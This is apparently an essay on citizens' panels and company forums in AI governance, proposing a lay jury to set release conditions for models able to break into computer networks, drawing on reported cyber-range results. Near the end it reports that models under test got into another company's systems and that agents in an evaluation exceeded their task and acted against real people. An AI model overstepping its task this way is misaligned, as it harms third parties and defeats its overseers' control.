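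According to Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, the forum's results guided notices that tell users about AI activity, informed the company's strategy on what chatbots remember, and helped designers choose a more neutral default style for AI agents. These effects are plausible, but it is hard to check whether the results "guided" or "informed" a decision. The page also calls support for using past conversations an "overwhelming consensus", whereas Broxmeyer, Meta's governance director, had reported a majority two years earlier.

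The 2024 forum asked 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa how AI agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences" and how agents and users should interact. Like the Brussels question about sharing out electricity, this assumes something that some participants might have wanted to dispute, in this case that agents should provide such experiences at all. Participants supported agents adapted to their culture and agents that remember conversations, especially if users have control over the memory. According to Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, they also favoured human-like agents that respond to emotional cues. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* names no product that changed as a result, and it uses promotional language, such as the claim that AI products will be "deeply empowering".

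In November 2025 Meta held another forum with Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, 503 people in India and the United States were happy to let AI agents do repetitive, low-risk tasks but cautious about complex medical or financial ones. They were more willing to let an agent act by itself if it needed their final approval.

These effects are hard to trace partly because of how Meta chooses panel topics. It looks for topics that affect a whole area of policy, not just a single product. Broad advice can be useful for years, as the company argues, but then no particular decision depends on the panel's answer.

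### Testing the charge of participation-washing

Mona Sloane and colleagues warn of participation-washing in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). They point out that AI already depends on huge numbers of people, such as data labelers, whose participation gives them no influence. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice, the last of which requires lasting relationships and a real share of power. Abeba Birhane and colleagues likewise warn in *Power to the People?* that companies can co-opt participation and that people confuse it with other activities such as consultation.

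| Exercise | Who set the question | What participants could reject | What became public | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic and its partner | Any principle, but not the chatbot | Votes, statements, code and both constitutions | One added principle |
| OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI | Particular answers | Rankings and reasons, changes adopted and refused | Changes to the Model Spec |
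| Meta, 2022 | Meta, with Stanford | Any of 56 proposals | Full results | One optional tool |
| Meta, 2023 and 2024 | Meta, with Stanford | Proposals about chatbots and agents | Full results | General influence on design in 2023, nothing specific in 2024 |

In every case, the company could refuse the advice, and nobody could ask it to withhold a product. That alone makes these exercises consultation, which is legitimate if the company describes it accurately. Anthropic called its exercise an experiment and published enough for outsiders to check almost every step. The exercise is not participation-washing, but it would become so if Anthropic cited it as evidence that the public had approved Claude's current values.

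OpenAI's survey looks most like what Sloane and colleagues call participation as work. Participants ranked a chatbot's answers and explained their choices, which is much the same task that AI companies pay raters to do and produces the same kind of data. Still, OpenAI published the proposals it refused, which Meta has not done for any of its forums. OpenAI admits that it did not ask participants whether its proposed changes reflected what they meant.

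The charge applies most strongly to Meta, even though its participants deliberated the most. In 2022 Meta's *Improving People’s Experiences Through Community Forums* presented the forums as "a new method for making decisions", and participants had good reason to expect the forums to make decisions. Meta has responded to criticism by publishing pages on the effects of its forums, and Stanford's lab promised to hold calls to tell past participants what had happened. A list of all 56 proposals, with Meta's answer to each, would be more convincing.

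### The companies' case, and their conflict of interest

Companies have some advantages over government commissions. Anthropic interviewed more people in a week than all the citizens' assemblies described so far combined, and in far more countries. A company can also test how the public's advice changes a model before adopting the advice, as Huang and colleagues did, whereas a parliament would have to persuade a developer to run the test. And a company can put a good idea into a product without waiting for a law. Companies can also fairly say that they remain responsible if a rule the public likes causes harm.

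A company that runs a public panel chooses the subject, pays for the panel and decides what to do with the answer, and it makes money if people come to like AI. In Meta's 2023 forum, the share of American participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, according to NBC News' *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI*. With 393 Americans taking part, that is a net change of about 18 people. Honest briefing could easily have caused the change, but a sceptic has no reason to assume it did when the host sells chatbots. Stanford's involvement makes crude manipulation unlikely, but Meta can still avoid subjects on which it would dislike the answer. Bringing in five more companies doesn't help much if all of them want people to use AI agents.

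A company could reduce this conflict by giving the money to an independent body and letting it choose the subject, the witnesses and the evaluators. It could also let a panel write some of the defaults for how its models behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, separates hard rules, which exist mainly to prevent serious harm, from defaults that users can change, such as tone. The company could promise that the panel's defaults will take effect after 60 days unless it publishes its reasons for refusing them. A bad default would do limited damage, and the public would find out whether the company keeps its promise.

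Others want public panels to be independent of the companies. Landemore urged AI companies in August to run a global consultation, but a month later, in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), called for a citizens' assembly independent of both the companies and national governments. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of randomly selected citizens to choose constitutions for AI models. An independent panel would remove the conflict of interest, but a company that didn't commission the panel has little reason to follow its advice unless a law or a large customer requires it to.

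## Putting the release of a powerful AI model to a jury

A panel independent of the AI companies could consider whether a particular model should be released and on what terms, a question that none of the companies' own forums addressed. So far, such panels have only been proposed. Running one would involve difficulties that a city council does not face when choosing software.

### New models arrive faster than a jury can meet

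The Brussels jury on electricity took about nine months from planning to results. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). If planning for a jury had begun that month and the process had taken as long as in Brussels, the jury would report in January 2027, when its evidence would already be out of date. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had taken over a much harder network, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in.

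The best approach is to ask the panel about a kind of model before anyone has built one. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* recommends a similar approach for emergencies.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, did something similar for gene technology in 1976, when Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for splicing genes from one species into another and the mayor feared a plague. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) describes how the city convened a review board of residents, including a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor. After months of hearings, the board let the research go ahead under safeguards much like those scientists had recommended the year before. Observer credits these clear rules with attracting biotechnology firms to the city, though the presence of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was probably a bigger reason. The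 useful lesson for AI is that the residents wrote general safeguards and did not have to approve each experiment.

Conditions written in advance can go out of date too. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building its hardest network, Zero Energy, and wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. A lay panel can't be expected to predict capabilities better than specialists. Its conditions should therefore describe the harm people want to avoid and leave the choice of tests to specialists. The panel also needs a way to meet again at short notice.

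### Evidence that nobody should publish

To decide how much risk to accept, jurors need to know how often a model succeeded in breaking into a network, what that cost and how the test differed from real life. AISI has made all of this public. Jurors don't need the commands the model typed, and a full account of the break-in could help criminals do the same.

Some disputes will still depend on secret evidence. A few members could hear it in a closed session, but security checks would take time and exclude some people, perhaps those with criminal records or relatives in certain countries, making the panel less representative of the population. It may be better for two evaluators from separate organisations to read everything and tell the panel whether the summary omits anything that might change its mind. People outside the panel would have to trust those evaluators, so this doesn't answer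 Lafont's objection about blind deference.

### One country's jury and everybody's risk

Cambridge had authority over a laboratory inside its own boundaries, but a model that a company releases in California is available in most of the world the same day. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) estimates that the United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union about 5%. Most people affected by these models therefore live in countries with little direct control over them.

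A country can still set conditions for its own market, and a company that wants customers there has a reason to meet them. How much this protects residents depends on the danger. A national rule deals with most of the risk that a chatbot gives teenagers bad advice, but it would not stop criminals from using a model to attack hospitals, because they can rent the model in another country.

A global panel would represent the people at risk much better. But it would have to persuade the US and Chinese governments, which together have authority over about 90% of the computing capacity, and neither has promised to listen to such a panel.

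### Rivals who may not wait

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He said companies in democracies should not slow down by more than America's lead over China, according to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him, but President Trump did not. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes the president as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". China's foreign ministry objected to fearmongering and "vicious competition". At their summit, the American and Chinese governments discussed a channel for talks on AI, but neither was willing to slow down, according to GZERO Media's *The world isn't governing AI fast enough* (2026).

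Requiring a citizens' panel to review releases would restrict companies less than slowing AI development would. A company that waits two months before selling a model to everyone can still use it internally and train the next one, so its country loses little of its technical lead. The company does lose income and perhaps customers, which gives it a good reason to resist, but that reason has little to do with competition with China.

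American voters may not share the president's priority either. In the five national polls Hendrix compares, between 55% and 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. A telephone poll is a poor way to find out what people would give up for a slower pace, including some of the lead over China, but a jury could spend a day discussing it.

### Who briefs the panel

Many of the leading experts on frontier models work for the companies that build them, used to work there, or rely on those companies for access to the models. A panel could therefore end up repeating the views of a small professional circle.

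People in that circle do at least disagree openly. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He added that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals. A panel could hear from someone like him, a company's safety staff, and then a hospital's head of computer security, who has to deal with the results. They could rebut one another's claims, as the two camps did in South Korea.

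Organisers can also check whether the outcome depends on how the panel is briefed. They could split the panel in two and have each half hear the witnesses in a different order, or hear different witnesses for the same side. If the halves reach opposite conclusions, the organisers should report this and hold another session before anyone relies on the result. This adds expense, but much less than a bad decision about a frontier model would.

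### Landemore's three tiers

Landemore, Sorota and Tang argued for sortition in their 2023 article *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern the AI revolution*. Landemore's August 2026 plan is more detailed and allows for the possibility that time is short.

The first tier of Landemore's plan is a worldwide consultation through chatbots. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February, and Google's and Meta's assistants have a similar reach, so companies could put the same questions to hundreds of millions of people within a week. They would ask what people want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models would turn the answers into a draft "constitution" within months, with separate results for each region so that disagreements stay visible. In the second tier, people would discuss the draft online, with AI facilitators. The third tier would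 be local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, leading to a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the draft. Landemore thinks the United Nations is the natural body to convene the global assembly.

The plan handles the need for speed well, since it produces a rough draft even if the later stages never happen. It also avoids the problem of secrecy, because nobody needs test results to say what AI should never do. Its weakness is in the first tier, where Landemore concedes that the users of these products may not represent humanity and that the models are not neutral. She cites an *Economist* investigation of 25 models, which often showed more extreme values than the average respondent in the 88 countries of the World Values Survey.

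Summaries of this kind also tend to lose unusual opinions. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, imagines 10,000 comments on a transport plan, of which 200 concern its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary might fold those 200 into a general "community impact" category or drop them altogether. If a consultation of 100 million people lost the same 2%, it would lose the views of two million. Weinberg wants independent tests of whether a tool protects minority views as well as human summarisers do, and would bar any tool that fails. Landemore suggests having several models work on the text together, because their disagreements would leave a record that people could check. That helps, but a few companies would still control all the models.

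Rivalry between countries is the harder problem for Landemore. She compares the finished text to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments cite and face consequences for ignoring. She suggests that countries that refuse to take part could lose access to joint safety research or to favourable deals on chips and computing. But the United States has most of the computing capacity, so other countries would find it much harder to use this threat against it than the reverse. The Declaration also took decades to gain its influence, so a similar text might shape the rules for future models but could not hold back the next one.

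### The stag hunt and the credible witness

A month later, Landemore and Audrey Tang addressed rivalry directly. They describe a race between AI companies inside a race between countries. The companies' main argument against binding rules is that China would win if they slowed down. They would lose that excuse if the race between the countries ended.

Landemore and Tang think such a race is more like a stag hunt, a game named after a story by Rousseau, than the prisoner's dilemma people usually take it for. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, a group of hunters can catch a stag, which will feed them for days, but only if all of them hold their positions. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, and the stag then escapes. Every hunter would rather have the stag, and goes after the hare only from fear that somebody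 else will.

Some invented numbers show why the difference matters. Suppose a country gets 6 from racing, whatever its rival does. If it paces itself, it gets 10 when the rival does the same and 0 when the rival races. Let *p* be the country's estimate of the chance that its rival will pace itself. Pacing is worth 10*p* on average, which is more than 6 if *p* is above 60%. If falling behind would be a disaster, worth −20 instead of 0, pacing is worth 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) on average, which is more than 6 only if *p* is above about 87%.

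Even two governments that want a slower pace may race if they don't trust each other enough. Landemore and Tang conclude that such governments need assurance, which requires verification and a witness all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. But a rival government has little reason to trust evaluators engaged by the companies and applying the companies' own limits. Landemore and Tang therefore want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments.

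The argument depends on what leaders think they would gain by winning. If the payoff for racing against a rival who holds back were changed to 15, a country would do better by racing even if it were certain its rival would pace itself, so a witness's assurance would not help. Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins suggests that he sees the race this way. He may be wrong about the value of winning, and an assembly might help persuade voters of that, but changing minds would take much longer than providing assurance.

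It is also unclear how well lay people can serve as witnesses. They can't inspect a data centre, so they would depend on evaluators, and a suspicious government would still want to know who those evaluators were. Chinese members would have to be free to criticise their own government, or Washington would dismiss their votes. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the researcher Nathan Lambert says that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still prefers to talk of pacing rather than a pause. An assembly might do better at deciding what limits would be fair to both sides, while technical inspectors report whether both sides are keeping to those limits.

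### A council that chooses constitutions

Frazier's proposal is less ambitious and has a clearer source of power. A council of 100 randomly selected Americans would serve for two years, after three months of briefing, and choose three constitutions for AI models. AI companies, research organisations, universities and members of the public who collected 100,000 signatures could submit constitutions for the council to consider. The federal government would then buy only models that follow one of the three chosen. A company could refuse, but it would lose the government's business, and Frazier expects other large customers to prefer approved models too.

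Nobody would have to convene a jury for each release, because the constitutions would last two years. If new abilities made a constitution inadequate, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could call the council back and suggest amendments. Frazier also does not ask any company to slow down, so the argument about China hardly applies.

The briefing of council members is the weak point. CAISI would probably play a central part in compiling and vetting their training material, supplied by experts from government and industry. It would also analyse the candidate constitutions, test models trained on them and advise when to reconsider. Frazier says CAISI would not select the constitutions, but members who learned most of what they knew from it might struggle to disagree with it. The council should have its own budget for outside advisers.

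A good constitution doesn't settle whether to release a model. It describes how the model should behave, but the danger in a cyberattack comes from what the model can do once someone has removed or bypassed its safeguards.

### Global assemblies and the United Nations

Connected by Data's *A permanent Global Citizens' Assembly* (2024) describes a plan to make permanent the experimental assembly held around the 2021 climate summit. In *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) report that organisers launched the permanent assembly in New York in September 2024 with support from countries including Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu. It was to begin with climate change and take up AI in early 2026. Patel directs the assembly and Wilson heads one of the organisations behind it, so they are describing their own plan.

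The plan's first recommendation is "institutional docking", which means attaching the assembly to an institution that will receive its advice. This is the right priority because so many panels had nobody to report to. But none of the three countries named as backers is home to a leading AI company.

Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) lists some cheaper options. In one, an expert group would have money to commission discussions of AI from existing panels, for instance by asking a standing climate assembly about AI's environmental effects. This would save months of recruitment, though members who joined to discuss the climate may know and care less about AI.

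The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants to put community assemblies and global citizen deliberation "at the heart of international AI governance", starting with the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its supporters include the Global Citizens' Assembly, the Ada Lovelace Institute and groups from India, Uganda and Senegal. It launched a white paper in July 2026 and, at the end of that month, sent recommendations for the next UN dialogue. In September it began designing a toolkit to help communities hold their own assemblies. Local meetings could reach people whom a chatbot consultation would miss. But the UN dialogue does not license AI models, so the campaign could at most influence what governments discuss there.

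| Proposal | Speed | Secret evidence | Borders | Rivalry | Briefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landemore's three tiers | A draft in months, the rest in years | Hardly needed | Worldwide | Relies on reputation and possible penalties | Companies' models run the first stage |
| Landemore and Tang's assembly | Suits a lasting agreement better than one release | Depends on evaluators | Worldwide | Helps if leaders want a shared slowdown | Depends on evaluators whom both sides trust |
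| Frazier's council | Rules last two years | Hardly needed | United States, with some effect elsewhere | Asks nobody to slow down | One agency has a large role |
| Global Citizens' Assembly and Citizens' Track on AI | Too slow for one release | Hardly needed for general advice | Worldwide | No power over the main rivals | Depends on the organisers |

The worldwide proposals have the best claim to represent the people affected but the least power over a release. Frazier's council would have some power but would use it on a different question. None of the proposals includes a procedure for the week when a company wants to release a model and evaluators have found something alarming.

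### An illustration: writing the conditions first

The following design is illustrative, and its sizes, dates and conditions are assumed. It covers one danger, models that can break into computer networks, in one country whose regulator can delay a release there. A standing panel sets the conditions, independent evaluators report whether a model meets them, and a small group of panel members meets again only if someone disputes the report.

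| When | What happens | Hours per member |
|---|---|---|
| Months 1 to 4 | Organisers send 10,000 letters and draw 60 members; an oversight group approves the witnesses | – |
| Months 5 and 6 | The panel meets for four weekends and writes its conditions | 56 |
| Month 7 | The regulator adopts the conditions or publishes its reasons for changing them | – |
| Every three months afterwards | The panel spends a day on new test results and revises its conditions | 7 |
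| Within a week of a dispute | Twelve members hear the case over two days | 14 |

At the usual response rate of 2 to 5%, the letters will produce 200 to 500 volunteers. Members serve for two years, and the organisers replace half of them each year, so that some members always remember why the panel chose its conditions. At $25 an hour, twice what Snohomish County paid, pay for the four weekends would total $84,000.

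The panel first decides which models its conditions apply to. It might choose any model that, with its safeguards off and without human help, can take over a well-defended company network in more than half its attempts. The evaluators choose the test and replace it when it becomes too easy. The conditions apply to every new version, so a company can't avoid them by calling a much stronger model an update.

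For such models, the panel might set four conditions for release to the general public:

- Outside testers have spent 200 hours trying to make the public version carry out a similar attack, and have failed.
- Hospitals, utilities and the makers of widely used software have had the model for 60 days, to find and repair their own weaknesses.
- The company keeps the model's weights, the files that would let anybody run it without safeguards, off the internet.
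- The company can cut off a user within an hour and reports serious misuse to the regulator within a day.

Specialists can say how long repairs usually take, but choosing 60 days is also a value judgement, because students and small firms go without a useful product while hospitals repair their systems. One panel might think 30 days is enough, and another might want 120.

At any time, 24 of the 60 members are on call, so each is on call for nearly five months a year. If each has a 70% chance of being free at short notice, the chance of finding the 12 needed for a hearing is 99%. With only 20 on call, it would fall to 89%. The evaluators might report on a Monday, the company would have until Wednesday to object, and the hearing would take place that weekend. The procedure would fit easily into a 30-day review.

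At least eight of the 12 must agree before the release can go ahead. Otherwise the company may offer the model only to vetted users until the regulator decides, which it must do within 14 days and with published reasons. Because the group is small, chance affects the result. If the full panel would split evenly on a case, 12 members drawn from it at random would approve the release about one time in six. If three-quarters of the panel would approve, the 12 would do so 87% of the time. The role of chance is one reason to leave the final decision to the regulator.

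### What the panel would have made of GPT-6.2 Astra

Such a panel would receive evidence like AISI's December report. AISI built Zero Energy with an American security company to resemble the network of a firm doing sensitive research. The models started with a connection to the network but no password, and had to gain control of the computers in its research section. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the typical time and cost, and Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* gives the number of runs.

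| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A witness should explain to the panel how much twelve successes prove. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would have a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. GPT-6.2 Astra's real success rate on this network is therefore very probably above 78%, and the panel's conditions would apply to the model.

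The report does not show whether GPT-6.2 Astra would meet the conditions, because AISI tested it without the public version's safeguards. The 200 hours of attempts to get past those safeguards would be a separate test, which the regulator should order at the same time.

Suppose the company disputes the finding. It could point out that a configuration error in a router let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the outer ones. Nobody was defending the network, and one of Windows' main protections was off for technical reasons. The company could also cite a second evaluator's report, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, in which the earlier of the two Astra models solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, which involve real software and hardware, but none of the "Elite" ones.

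AISI could answer that the results show only the least the models can do, a view Engadget reports it holds. The National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on computer security, said the tests did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But it said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

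The 12 members could not work out how much the router error mattered, and they shouldn't try, but they could ask how long it would take to find out. Twelve more runs at the median cost would come to about $2,000, and they would take a day or two if AISI ran them side by side once somebody had repaired the router. The members would then have to decide who bears the risk in the meantime, the company that loses a week of sales or the organisations that the model might help somebody attack. A jury can fairly decide that, and most juries would probably tell the company to wait a week, though the decision would be harder if repairing the test took three months.

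### Who would have to give the panel its power

In the European Union, the Commission can already restrict a model's access to the market. It could convene a panel now and promise to consider the panel's conditions when using that power, but making those conditions binding would require new legislation. In Britain, Parliament would have to act first, because AISI can test models but can't block their release.

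The United States matters most and would be the most difficult. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the Democrats will have at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats. A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, which Wiblin thinks an AI bill could get. But President Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even with every Democrat's vote, the bill would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin mentions using bills that Congress has to pass anyway as one way to make progress despite the veto. Making the panel's conditions a requirement for federal contracts, as Frazier suggests for constitutions, would be a smaller request than requiring a licence for every release.

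Companies could also accept the conditions by contract. Amodei and Altman both say the industry should pace itself, and each could commit his company to a panel's conditions for a year. A company that did so alone might lose customers to a competitor, so a joint commitment would be more likely to last. Without a law, though, any company could leave the agreement as soon as a condition became expensive.

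### Where the design could fail

A release panel would miss harm that happens before release. The OpenAI models were still being tested when they got into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. To cover such cases, the panel would also need to set conditions for testing and for a company's own use of its models, and evaluators would have to work inside the company all the time.

The evidence could also fail to arrive. In August AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had exceeded their task and taken action against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and could resume most of its testing only around the end of September. A company would reasonably object to waiting weeks because of an evaluator's accident, but releasing the model untested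 would be worse, so the regulator should contract with a second evaluator in advance.

Other developers may soon make the conditions less useful. AISI expects models with downloadable weights could have comparable cyber abilities in 2027. In its 2025 tests, AISI found such models were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones, and the gap has since narrowed. If a foreign developer publishes such a model, no panel can set conditions for its use. Giving hospitals 60 days of early access would still have helped, because they could have fixed some of their weaknesses before attackers had a model without safeguards, but delaying the public version would matter much less by then.

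Members who meet the same evaluators every three months for two years could start to think like them, which would weaken the reason for having a lay panel. Replacing half the members each year reduces this risk but leaves some of those on call with little experience, so new members should attend the full four weekends before they hear a case.

The panel's greatest weakness is probably its lack of political support. The first time it delayed a popular model, the company would blame the panel for lost jobs and the government would worry about falling behind. Sixty people drawn by lot have no voters or organisation to defend them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy relies too much on sortition and deliberation and should pay more attention to lasting publics and how they shape collective behaviour. A release panel would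 therefore need hospitals, trade unions, consumer groups and political parties to care enough about its conditions to defend them. The panel should hear from these groups while it writes the conditions, before any particular model is in dispute.
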